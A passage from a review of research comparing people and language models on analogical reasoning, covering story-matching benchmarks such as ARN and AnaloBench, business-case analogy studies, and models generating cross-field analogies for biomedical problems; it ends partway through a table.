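In one question, a mother hears nothing from her daughter at college and trusts that all is well, since the daughter would call if something were wrong. In the near analogy, another parent takes comfort from the absence of bad news. In the near distractor, a mother hears nothing from her son because he is too absorbed in his new life to think of her. All three stories are about a silent student, but only the first two show that no news is good news. A far analogy pairs stories about different subjects. In one, Bob's colleagues each change his spreadsheet until nobody can use it, and in the matching story a couple salt a dinner until it is inedible.

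Each of the 1,096 questions pairs one analogy with one distractor. The models were prompted to look for a shared high-level message. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each combination. Guessing would score 50%.

| Solver | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
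| GPT-4 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 57.1 | 29.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.1 | 81.3 | 50.4 | 21.7 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion parameters | 60.7 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 74.6 |
| Most similar story vector | 84.3 | 71.5 | 12.6 | 1.0 |

The human figures come from two research assistants who answered 120 of the questions. GPT-4 scored nearly as well as the assistants when the right story resembled the original. When only the wrong story resembled the original, GPT-4 chose the wrong story about 70% of the time.

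The way Sourati and colleagues built the questions exaggerates this contrast for both far and near analogies. The method in the table's last row turns each story into a single vector and picks the candidate closest to the original. The researchers had used the same vectors to choose each far analogy, picking the story with the same proverb that was farthest from the original. The method's 1.0% is therefore close to guaranteed, and any solver that relies on overall similarity will do worse than guessing. ePiC had no near analogies, so GPT-3.5 drafted them and the researchers edited the drafts. In those questions the right story was partly machine-written, while an online worker had written the wrong one, often in clumsier English. The smoother prose may have made some models more likely to choose the right story.

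UnifiedQA, a model trained specifically to answer questions, did best on the hardest combination and poorly on the easiest. Sourati and colleagues attributed this to its training and tested that explanation on other question-answering models. On the hardest combination, Macaw and the largest FlanT5 model scored about 36%, which was better than GPT-4 but still worse than guessing, while the smaller FlanT5 models scored lower than GPT-4. Support for the explanation is mixed.

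When the prompt included solved examples whose answers began by stating each story's proverbial message, the GPT models gained up to 30 points on far analogies, though their scores on near analogies fell. So these models could often work out a story's message, but they didn't reliably do so unless the prompt showed them how.

### Eighteen stories from 1993

Before ARN, the usual test was a set of 18 problems that Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus published in 1993. In one, a mule called Julius sees some pears on a window sill, suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but they are too high to reach and he is disappointed. Both candidate matches are about Cindy and some records she can't afford. In the correct one, she suspects the records are bad, wants to buy them to check, and is disappointed when she can't. In the wrong one, she wants the records, gets over her disappointment and then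 decides they are probably boring.

The two Cindy stories share their characters and most of their events, so the subject doesn't help the solver choose between them. They differ in which events lead to which. The solver needs little background knowledge because the text states most of the causes and motives.

Webb and colleagues gave the problems to GPT-3 and to 54 people. People got about 85% right and GPT-3 got 67%, according to the summary in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025). This was one of the few tasks in Webb and colleagues' study on which GPT-3 did worse than people.

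Lewis and Mitchell noticed in GPT-4's detailed results that it did better when the right story came first. They repeated the test with GPT-4 and 240 people recruited online. They also rewrote the right stories, because the originals often followed the source story sentence by sentence ("Naturally, this was rather disappointing" in one, "Needless to say, she became somewhat disappointed" in the other). The table gives the percentage correct.

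| Solver | Right story first | Right story second | Both orders | Both orders, right story rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, data from Webb and colleagues | 89 | 61 | 75 | – |
| GPT-4, repeated test | 100 | 72 | 86 | 72 |
| People, repeated test | 78 | 78 | 78 | 70 |

The order of the answers made no difference to people, but it changed five of GPT-4's answers out of 18 in both sets of data, which makes an accident less likely. The effect of rewriting the stories is much less certain. GPT-4 dropped from 31 correct answers out of 36 to 26, but people also did worse, and GPT-4 still scored about the same as people on the rewritten stories. Lewis and Mitchell caution that 18 stories are too few to measure the size of these effects.

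Inani and colleagues found some support for the suspicion about surface similarity. They used BERT, a 2018 language model, to turn each story into a vector, then picked the candidate whose vector was closer to the source's. This method got 14 of the 18 problems right, as good as the online participants, without comparing causes. However, the margins were small, and the problems that were easy for BERT were not the ones that were easy for people.

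They then tested four newer models, asking each question 100 times with the right story first in half of the runs. In a second version, the model first wrote hints about what mattered in the stories, then answered with those hints in the prompt.

| Model | Plain question (%) | With the model's own hints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.3 | 74.7 |
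| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 85.4 | 91.5 |

The hints helped every model, and with them the two larger models beat the 84.7% that people scored in the data from Webb and colleagues. But the hints nearly give away the answer. In the published example's source story, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office after the principal raises only his own salary. GPT wrote in its hint that the sailor in Story A also acts out of revenge, while the sailor in Story B seems merely impatient. By writing this, the model has already solved the problem, and the last step only has to copy the result. The printed template for writing hints also puts the right story first. If the researchers always used that order, a preference for the first story could have raised the scores.

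People and the models mostly had difficulty with different problems. Across the 18 problems, only GPT-4o-mini's scores without hints correlated significantly with people's scores (.53). A model can therefore match people's average score while having difficulty with different problems.

### Longer stories

The stories in these tests are a few sentences long. In *AnaloBench*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the same analogies in stories of different lengths. Four of the researchers wrote analogies to sentences taken mostly from lists of idioms and metaphors, using three random words each time to encourage unusual subjects. "You can't pour from an empty cup", for example, led to "A fallen tree cannot provide shade" and "It's hard to love with a broken heart". This produced 340 one-sentence stories in 47 groups, with every story in a group analogous to the others. GPT-4 then expanded each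 sentence into versions of about 10 and 30 sentences.

The main task was to pick the one analogous story out of four. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Solver | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 66.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion parameters | 71.8 | 51.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3 | 46.4 | 30.8 |
| Claude 2 | 68.2 | 30.2 | 25.9 |
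| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Most models scored close to chance on 30-sentence stories. Larger models did better on single sentences, but size made little difference on the longer stories.

People's scores also fell by over 20 points when the stories grew from one sentence to ten, so part of the difficulty must come from the expanded stories. When GPT-4 turns a sentence about an empty cup into a page about Maria's exhaustion, it adds events that could support other comparisons. Beyond ten sentences, people stopped getting worse. Some found the longest stories easier than the middle-length ones, because the extra detail helped settle what a story was about. The extra detail seems to have been mostly unhelpful to the models.

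The size of the gap at 30 sentences is unclear. GPT-4 is about 13 points behind people in the table, but 28.8 points behind in the paper's introduction. Ye and colleagues also analysed separately the questions that people had answered correctly, and GPT-4 got only 22.7% of these right at 30 sentences, or about five out of 22. The human scores come from 30 to 50 questions per length, and three people discussed their disagreements before agreeing on one answer, so they probably did better than a typical person would alone.

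A second task came closer to testing retrieval. The model saw a story and a bank of 200 others and had to list the ten most analogous. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly better than random on single sentences but was close to random on the longer stories. Claude 2 was close to random at every length. With 30-sentence stories, the bank ran to about 110,000 tokens, so the models may have failed because of the amount of text rather than the difficulty of recognizing analogies. Ye and colleagues did not collect human scores for this task because the reading would have cost too much.

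### Ranking twenty candidates

By 2026, questions in ARN's three-story format had become "trivially solvable", as McGovern and colleagues found in preliminary experiments, so they used a ranking task instead. They also argued that people judge parallels by degree, so one story may be a better match than another even when neither is a good match.

They removed badly written stories from ARN, which left 872. For each story they gathered 20 candidates, some with the same proverb and some without, including near and far examples of both. The model scored each candidate from 0 to 10, and the candidates were ranked by score.

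The main measure is mean average precision. Suppose that $R$ of the candidates share the original story's proverb, and that they appear at ranks $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_R$ in the model's list. The average precision for that story is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

If the model ranks the three right stories first, third and sixth, the average precision is $(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3$, or about 0.72. A list with all the right stories at the top scores 1. Averaging this score over all the stories gives the mean average precision. A second measure, pairwise accuracy, is roughly the chance that a right story ranks above a wrong one, so a random order scores 0.5.

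| Model | Mean average precision | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.818 | 0.892 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.816 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.349 | 0.494 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.348 | 0.451 |

The two leading models, both from late 2025, usually rank a right story first. The small Llama models did no better than chance in pairwise accuracy. A random order can easily produce their ranking score of 0.35. For example, shuffling a list of 20 stories that includes five right ones gives an average score of about 0.35.

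Surface similarity does not easily explain the large models' success. McGovern and colleagues compared the stories by shared words, grammar and general meaning, without using a large language model. The scores for pairs with the same proverb were distributed much like those for pairs with different proverbs. No people ranked the candidates, so it is unclear how far 0.82 is from the best possible score. The gap may not be large, because some of the stories could illustrate more than one proverb.

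The researchers also trained probes on the activations of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to see whether it encoded more than its answers showed. For the stories, it apparently did not, since the best probe reached 0.35, about the same as prompting, and comparing the activations by cosine similarity gave 0.32.

McGovern and colleagues ran the same comparison on a rhetoric task built from 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert had marked parallel phrases. One such series translates as "satiety might thirst, strength might be weakened, health might be wounded, life might die". Given one phrase, the model had to find the others among phrases from the same sermon. The probe scored 0.93, while prompting the same Llama model scored only 0.18. The researchers interpret the gap as evidence that the model contains knowledge it can't use when prompted.

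Another of their results makes this reading doubtful. Parallel phrases are usually next to each other, and a program given only the distance between two phrases in the text scored 0.984, better than any probe. The activations came from the model's reading of the whole sermon, so the probe could have picked up signs of how close the phrases were. The prompts listed the candidates in random order, which removed most of that information, so the probe and the prompted model were solving different problems. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.9 from the prompts alone, so the task can be solved without distance information, and Llama did fail at it. But the probe's success is weak evidence that Llama had recognised the rhetoric.

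### A language model writes the description

A language model can now write the descriptions that people had to prepare for a mapping program such as SME. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called YARN. A language model breaks each story into events and describes them in more abstract terms, and then an ordinary program does the mapping.

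One of their examples from ARN is about Johnny, who has too much work, keeps at it and gets a raise. The right match is about a woman who is devastated by a breakup, goes reluctantly to a party and meets someone there. Tomorrow is their second anniversary. The distractor is about a man who works hard for ten years, asks for a raise, is refused and decides to slack off. YARN describes some of Johnny's events like this:

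| Event | General meaning | Value for the main character | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny had too many projects | Workload | Struggle | Main event |
| Johnny kept working hard | Dedication | Effort | Action |
| Johnny's boss offered a raise | Reward | Gain | Conclusion |

A fourth kind of description sums up all the events at one stage of the story in a phrase, such as "reward for dedication", and can then sum up the whole story.

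The mapping program takes two events $p_1, p_2$ from one story and two events $q_1, q_2$ from the other, and scores the match by comparing the vectors of their descriptions:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(p_1, q_1) + \cos(p_2, q_2)\big)$$

The method starts with the best-scoring matches, adds others as long as no event has two partners, and chooses the candidate with the highest total. This follows Gentner's one-to-one rule but departs from her theory by scoring each pair of events separately, without checking whether $p_1$ is connected to $p_2$ as $q_1$ is to $q_2$. Causes affect the score only if the language model has already included them in the descriptions.

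Khojasteh and colleagues tested YARN with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used ARN and 360 four-option questions based on the 24,000 story pairs in *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). In that earlier paper, ChatGPT got about 30% of the multiple-choice questions right, and people got over 85%. The table gives the percentages for Qwen.

| Method | StoryAnalogy | ARN, near analogies | ARN, far analogies |
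|---|---|---|---|
| Model maps the events itself | 37 | 52 | 52 |
| Model maps the events itself, reasoning in steps | 41 | 79 | 42 |
| Mapping program, original events | 17 | 67 | 24 |
| Mapping program, general meanings | 41 | 67 | 46 |
| Mapping program, general meanings and values | 46 | 63 | 47 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 |

Abstract descriptions clearly helped the mapping program, which did worse than guessing on two of the three tests without them. Llama also improved with them, from 16% to 45% on StoryAnalogy. But no version in the table beat guessing on far analogies, which the system was built for.

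The comparison also favors YARN, because the model working alone saw only a list of events and had to map them. When Qwen read ordinary text and looked for the stories' messages, it scored 44% on StoryAnalogy, two points below YARN, and 88% on ARN's near analogies, far above YARN.

The model's errors show where it missed unstated knowledge. It described the second anniversary as "relationship-anniversary", which is true but misses the point that the woman has recovered. It described a character's joke as "message speech", although the character was joking to cope with difficulty. The vectors also caused errors, because those for "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" come out as similar, and the Johnny question can lead to the same mistake.

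Chalmers, French and Hofstadter would have expected some of this, because YARN describes each story separately. Khojasteh and colleagues acknowledge that a description suited to one story may not help match it with another, and suggest describing the two together in future.

YARN did beat guessing on all four of ARN's combinations when Qwen reduced each whole story to a single phrase. With only one phrase per story, though, the mapping step does nothing.

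### Plots or proverbs?

Given that result, ARN may not need mapping at all. A solver could work out which proverb each story illustrates and choose the story with the same one. The gain from stating each story's message first, in the experiments by Sourati and colleagues, fits this account. So does Qwen's drop from 88% to 52% on near analogies when Khojasteh and colleagues asked it to map events instead of inferring messages.

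For some of ARN's pairs, mapping would give the wrong answer. In one story, a pastor spends so much time preaching to others that he neglects his own children, who grow up as unbelievers. In its partner, a devout father takes his children to worship and passes on his faith. Both stories illustrate the same saying, probably that charity begins at home, but the first shows what happens when people ignore it and the second what happens when they follow it. Khojasteh and colleagues also found pairs that share only an outcome. In a preliminary test, they replaced similarity scores with a check for whether two statements contradict each other, and reached 60% on far analogies with near distractors, the hardest combination.

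Finding the proverb still takes unstated knowledge. The turkey story doesn't state that people judge their old decisions by what they have learned since, so a model that pairs it with a failed takeover has to supply that itself. The 0.82 scored by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 is good evidence that they can. But this knowledge is easy for models to pick up, because ARN uses only a couple of hundred proverbs, all of them familiar English sayings explained on many web pages. The ePiC stories have also been public since 2022, so the models may have met some of them with their proverbs attached. Ye and colleagues remarked in 2024 that proverbs no longer challenged modern models, and their own stories start from idioms. None of these studies used the kind of filter that Lee and colleagues applied to word pairs, which kept only the items whose facts a model had been shown to know. A wrong ranking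 could therefore mean that the model didn't know the proverb or that it knew the proverb but didn't connect it to the story.

A better test would use plots that no saying covers, or plots where the familiar saying matches the wrong answer. Some of the 18 older stories do this, apparently on purpose. Julius and his pears resemble Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour, except that Julius has doubts about the pears before he fails to reach them. The wrong Cindy story follows the fable. In another problem, a mockingbird sings all summer and then asks a squirrel for food, as the grasshopper asks the ant, but the squirrel refuses because the singing is terrible. In the wrong candidate, a mother refuses her son a loan because he wasted his time while she worked, which follows the moral of the original fable.

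The mockingbird problem is one of four on which Inani and colleagues found that models did notably worse than people. They suggest that the models lost track of the reason for the refusal. The models may instead have recognised the fable and filled in the reason from the familiar version. One problem can't show which explanation is right, but a larger set of altered fables could, because a solver who relied on the familiar moral would consistently pick the wrong story.

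## Business cases: choosing which past case applies

The story tests always supplied the right match, either on the page or in a bank of candidates. Someone with a real problem usually has to recall a useful past case, then reject others that only seem to fit. Psychologists have studied the difficulty of recalling such cases for more than forty years, and a 2026 study of business problems compares people and language models at rejecting the misleading ones.

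### The general and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

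Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but a large force would set off the mines on them. The general sends small groups down different roads at the same time, and together they take the fortress. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the roads to paths through the body. The solver still has to add the fact that rays can enter the body from several sides, which isn't in the puzzle.

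The table combines three of the experiments. The percentages include a few partial solutions.

| What the students had done | Told that a story might help? | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Read no story | – | 8% of 50 |
| Read the general's story and could look back at it | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Memorised it along with two unrelated stories | No | 20% of 15 |
| Memorised it along with two unrelated stories | Yes | 92% of 12 |
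| Memorised it alone | No | 41% of 17 |
| The same 17 students, after a hint (total) | Yes | 76% of 17 |

The hint didn't say which story might help, or how. Among the students who memorised three stories, those with and without the hint remembered the general's story about equally well (32 and 34 of its 43 statements). So most students without the hint could probably have used the story, but 12 of the 15 said it never occurred to them to try. The groups are small, but the gap between 20% and 92% is too large to be chance.

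One student in an earlier experiment remembered a source the researchers hadn't planned, an advertisement about using lasers from several angles to repair the broken filament in an expensive light bulb without damaging the glass. Lasers look much more like medical rays than soldiers do, which fits the view that people tend to recall cases that resemble the new problem on the surface.

A source can also mislead. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Ten of those 24 then proposed spreading the radiation over time, compared with three of the other 21. This doesn't work, because the tumour and the healthy tissue in front of it still get the same dose. The students had been told to write down every idea, so some may not have thought it would work. Even the helpful story narrowed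 people's thinking. Among students who read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue in some way, compared with only 2% of those who had read about the general.

A follow-up study, *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), looked for ways to help people notice the connection without a hint. Stating the story's general principle did little when people had only one story. Reading two analogous stories before the puzzle helped, although another team later failed to find the effect. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), the better people in the 1983 study described what the two stories shared, the more often they transferred the solution. Presumably, someone who has put the principle into words can recognise it in a medical problem as well as in a military story.

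### Two stories and two problems

Someone who knows several past cases still has to choose the one that applies. Suppose a drone manufacturer wants to stop selling drones and charge customers by the flight hour instead. Rolls-Royce's "power by the hour" scheme for jet engines is a better source than razors and blades, because Rolls-Royce, like the drone company, would keep the machine, charge for its use and pay when it breaks down. Many managers would think of razors and blades, another durable product with a steady income attached, but razor companies make their profit on the blades, while the drone company would own the drones and pay for the spare parts. Seeing the difference requires knowing how each company earns its money.

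The example comes from Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, a study by three business-school researchers. They call the choice between candidate sources the matching problem, and they tested it with two stories and two business problems:

- The first story is about a doctor who treats a tumour with several weak beams from different angles. It fits the problem of a coastal factory that can no longer afford shipping by sea. Neither road nor rail can carry all its supplies, and an airport is impossible. The intended answer is to split the supplies between routes that converge on the factory.
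- The second story is about shipwrecked sailors who said that dolphins had pushed them to land. In fact dolphins push people in every direction, and only the sailors who reached an island came home to tell the tale. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from those who made it through. It fits the problem of a company whose voluntary training course seemed to raise productivity by 23%. When the company made the course compulsory, productivity fell by 8%. The 23% was the average for those who had finished the course, and anyone it didn't suit had been free to quit.

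Each of 199 students at a French business school read and summarised both stories and then worked on one problem. Of the students, 92 got a hint that one of the stories could be used, and 107 did not. Sen and colleagues put eight language models through the same steps, with 16 fresh runs per model for each combination of problem and hint condition, or 512 runs in all.

A solution counted as correct if it contained the right chain of causes, such as a biased sample leading to a false generalisation. GPT-5, which was not one of the models tested, scored the solutions, and its scores matched earlier human scores on 82% of the students' answers.

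An earlier version of the study, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, had the same students but only one model, GPT-4, with 15 runs per combination. It gives the full counts, which make the pattern easier to check. These are the percentages of correct solutions:

| Solver | Factory, no hint | Factory, hint | Training course, no hint | Training course, hint |
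|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6.3 | 8.7 | 20.3 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 100 |

GPT-4 needed the hint for the factory case but not for the training course. When asked, it answered that it had used neither story in any of the runs without a hint. It probably recognised survivorship bias, a textbook idea, from the description of the course, and a solver who already knows the general principle doesn't need the dolphin story.

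Among the eight models in the later study, the three that reason at length before answering (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 3 mini and o3-mini) solved 60% to 100% of the problems with a hint.

### Missing a good case and using a bad one

After each problem, the researchers recorded which stories the solver claimed to have used. A solver can make two kinds of mistake here, and each has its own rate:

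$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{fitting stories not used}}{\text{all fitting stories}} \qquad \text{false-use rate} = \frac{\text{unfit stories used}}{\text{all unfit stories}}$$

Each solver was given one story that fit the problem and one that didn't. With a hint, 30 of the 92 students used the fitting story and 62 missed it (a miss rate of 67%), while 12 used the unfit story (a false-use rate of 13%). GPT-4, also with a hint, used the fitting story in all 30 runs, but it used the unfit one in 29 of them. The table gives both rates with and without the hint, calculated from the counts that Puranam and colleagues published.

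| Solver | Miss rate | False-use rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no hint | 85% | 4% | 89% |
| Students, hint | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| GPT-4, no hint | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4, hint | 0% | 97% | 97% |

A more willing solver misses fewer good cases but uses more bad ones. The last column is the sum of these two rates, which shows whether the solver can tell good cases from bad. A solver who picked stories by tossing a coin would have rates of 50% and 50%, and one who used every story would have 0% and 100%, so both would total 100%. By this measure, GPT-4 hardly distinguished between good and bad cases, and the students did so only a little.

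Sen and colleagues describe the same pattern in terms of recall and precision. Recall is the share of fitting stories that a solver uses, and precision is the share of the used stories that fit. With a hint, the students had low recall (.26 for the tumour story and .39 for the dolphins) and fairly high precision (.67 and .75). Most models had almost perfect recall and lower precision. The researchers therefore suggest having models propose many analogies and managers reject the bad ones. They argue that a bad analogy can do more harm than a missed one. Kodak, for example, had done well by copying Gillette's razor-and-blade pricing for cameras and film, but then treated digital images as if they were film and never recovered.

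The students' precision depends heavily on the study's design, in which half of the stories fit. Suppose a manager had 100 old cases, of which 10 applied, and made both kinds of mistake as often as the students with a hint did. The manager would choose about 3 of the 10 good cases and 12 of the 90 bad ones, so only about one in five of the chosen cases would fit. At GPT-4's error rates, the manager would choose 10 good cases and 87 bad ones. People may well filter cases better than GPT-4 did, but these students would not have filtered them well. The researchers also didn't test whether people can filter a model's suggestions, and they leave that for future work.

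Twelve students with a hint said that they had used the tumour story on the factory problem, but only four of the 46 who had that problem and a hint solved it. At least eight of the twelve therefore chose the right story but failed to apply its solution. The difficulty of the factory problem probably explains more of the gap between these students and those in the 1983 experiments than the need to choose between stories, which Sen and colleagues suggest as a partial cause. Students in 1980 who memorised three stories also had to choose, and 11 of 12 succeeded with a hint, although their choice was easier because the two extra stories were written to be as unhelpful as possible.

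### How far the tradeoff holds

Sen and colleagues describe their comparison as an exploratory snapshot of a changing field. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small. The researchers submitted the paper in May 2025, and *Strategy Science* published it online in February 2026.

In the paper's own results, the tradeoff weakens in the better models. With a hint, the reasoning models' precision rose from zero to as much as 90%, and their recall from near zero to about 100%. The general claim that models find many analogies and people judge them well therefore fits the older models best.

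In the published scores for the eight models, Mistral 7B, the smallest, had zero recall but an overall accuracy of 80% to 100%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if half of the pairings fit, a solver that misses all of them can't be right more than 50% of the time. The later paper counts a hit only if the answer also contains the right chain of causes, so runs that failed to solve the problem may not have been counted among the fitting cases at all. If so, the near-perfect recall of the other models partly means that they named the right story whenever they had solved the problem.

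The models that misused a story made different kinds of mistake. GPT-4 took the dolphins as a reason to deliver the factory's supplies with underwater drones, a match based only on the sea. The reasoning models more often built a coherent argument on the wrong causes. They inferred from the split beam that one size doesn't fit all, and recommended separate training for each department. This is not entirely wrong, since the course evidently suited some people better than others, but it misses why the pilot looked so good. Sen and colleagues score answers only as right or wrong, although they acknowledge that real analogies are better or worse by degrees.

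A larger limit is that neither people nor models had to search for a relevant story. Both stories had appeared a few minutes earlier, and for the models they were still in the prompt. Perfect recall under these conditions is much easier than thinking of Rolls-Royce when the question is about drones. As *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* points out, the best source may share no words or topic with the problem.

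The balance between the two mistakes also depended on one sentence of the prompt. GPT-4 went from using no story to using nearly every story when the prompt included a hint that one of them could help. Sen and colleagues suspect that models treat such a hint as an instruction to produce an analogy. GPT-3 depended on a hint in a similar way in 2022, when Webb and colleagues gave it the general's story among distracting ones. It didn't use the story until they added the hint from 1980, and then it named the general and gave the right solution. A fairer hint would include the possibility that neither story applies, and a fairer test would include problems for which that is true. Without such problems, the test can't penalize a model that always finds an analogy.

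### Past cases in working systems

Some systems already have a model choose the source. *The Living Library*, a 2026 paper, describes how a conversational system for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library answers visitors' questions about things Roosevelt never saw, such as social media or electric cars. One model picks a story from the 108 titles and one-line summaries in its prompt, briefly explains why it is relevant, and composes a search for related letters and book excerpts. A second model then answers in Roosevelt's voice.

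The system is designed to favor using a case even when the fit is poor. The researchers decided against refusing questions that lack a good match because they considered refusals unengaging. The system also doesn't repeat stories, so the best match may be unavailable the second time a topic comes up. This is reasonable in a museum, where a weak parallel does little harm.

A weak parallel matters more when a model decides on refunds or insurance claims. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models use past cases given to them in the prompt. They wrote requests that a model sometimes approved and sometimes denied under the written rules. They paired each request with three past cases nearly identical to it, and changed the facts and the recorded decisions of those cases separately.

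In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. In one past case, the hot water ran out because the guests had left the tap running for an hour, and in another, the guest complained three weeks after leaving. Neither reason for denial applies to the new guest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request in three of six runs without past cases, in none when these cases were marked as denied, and in all six when they were marked as approved.

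Changing the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points across 65 requests. Adding a sentence warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points, and telling the model not to rely on them reduced it only to 29. So prompting weakens the influence of past decisions here too, but doesn't remove it. The largest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not follow the recorded decisions.

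The facts of past cases still swayed the models when the researchers removed the decisions. All six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve a new request when shown past cases that clearly deserved approval than when shown cases that clearly deserved denial. For example, ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a flat with no water at all. But an old case without a decision doesn't show where the line between approval and denial falls, and the written rules had not changed.

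These cases resemble the new one in almost every detail, so finding them takes no insight. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues used a keyword search to choose the cases from a store, and DeepSeek's decisions again followed the recorded ones, by 25 points. A keyword search finds cases that share words with the request, so for a patient with a tumour it would return other patients and not the story of the general.

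## Inventing analogies between distant fields

Someone who invents an analogy between distant fields has to find the source without a list of candidates, and often without any shared words to search for. They also have to find something useful in the source, usually a method that people in the target field don't use.

Inventing an analogy between distant fields takes knowledge of both. The inventor has to know which relations matter in the target field and why the usual methods fail there. They also have to know that a suitable method exists in the source field and what makes it work, because it will fail in the target if those conditions are missing. Expertise helps a great deal. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people explained what a floating balloon is like. Novices typically named other things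 in the air, such as a kite or a leaf, while geoscientists mostly named things that rise for the same reason, such as warm water in a cold sea. Few people are experts in two distant fields, but a language model is trained on text about nearly every field.

### Looking for methods in other fields

Models tend to repeat themselves when people ask them for research ideas. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for 50 solutions each to the same biomedical problem. On average, only 86 of the 150 solutions were different, and they came from about seven fields. To cure this, the researchers had the model build an analogy before it looked for a solution:

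1. The model lists the objects in the problem, the role of each and the relations between them. It then picks another field with similar relations and matches the objects. The prompt tells it to match by function, so "delivers payload" is a good reason for a match and "is liquid" is not.
2. A second request gives the model the problem and the analogy, and asks for a published method from the other field that deals with the shared relations. The prompt forbids a direct search for biomedical solutions.

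The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. In the first, the model just looks for a solution. In the second, it names another field and looks for a method there, without spelling out an analogy. The 50 test problems came from biomedical papers that borrowed an idea from another field. A model reworded the problems to remove hints of that field.

To measure variety, the researchers used the Vendi Score. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all pairs of solutions, divided by the number of solutions, then

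$$\text{Vendi Score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 for 150 identical solutions and 150 for solutions that have nothing in common. These are the averages per problem for the three models together:

| Method | Different fields | Different solutions | Vendi Score of the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a solution | 7.4 | 86.4 | 5.8 |
| Name another field first | 7.9 | 99.0 | 8.3 |
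| Build an analogy first | 27.6 | 133.3 | 15.9 |

Building an analogy clearly increased variety, but the size of the increase differed widely between models. Compared with naming a field first, it raised the number of fields from 3.2 to 15.4 for Gemini and from 3.6 to 4.5 for GPT-5.2. The baseline was also easy to beat, because each solution came from a separate request that didn't include the earlier solutions. Asking for 50 different ideas in one conversation might produce much less repetition.

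### New, but less reasonable

The researchers tested novelty by checking whether anyone had already applied the proposed method to the problem. One model wrote three queries for a database of papers, a program kept the ten papers closest to the proposal, and another model read them. It judged 50% to 69% of the solutions found by analogy to be new, depending on the model that proposed them. This share fell to 22% to 38% when the proposing model had only named another field, and to 2% to 9% when it had just looked for a solution.

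A method can pass this test because nobody thought of it, or because everyone who did could see that it wouldn't work. Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 solutions found by analogy with 50 found by naming another field, with two raters for each pair. They judged the solution found by analogy more novel in 78% of their votes, but they called only 67% of these solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of the others. They also agreed little about which ones were reasonable (a kappa of .155, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's scores for how well each analogy would help solve the problem were also lower for the analogies built first (averaging 6.9 to 8.0 out of 10) than for those implicit in the solutions from a named field (8.5 to 8.7).

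In one published example, the problem was to predict how populations of T cells, a kind of immune cell, recognise their targets. The model matched the cells' receptors to the signatures that security software uses to recognise known attacks. It then proposed PAYL, a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. PAYL doesn't use signatures, so the solution doesn't use the analogy's central match. For the same problem, naming a field first led to a theory from ecology that predicts how common each species in a community will be. This theory is less surprising but seems easier to apply to a population of cells.

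### From chess to drug design

The researchers also tried four of the solutions. One concerned oligonucleotides, short strands of DNA or RNA that can serve as drugs. A strand's effect depends on which motifs (short runs of units) it contains and where they are. The model proposed an analogy with chess programs, which use tables of each piece's value on each square.

| Chess | Oligonucleotide |
|---|---|
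| A piece | A motif |
| A square on the board | A position in the strand |
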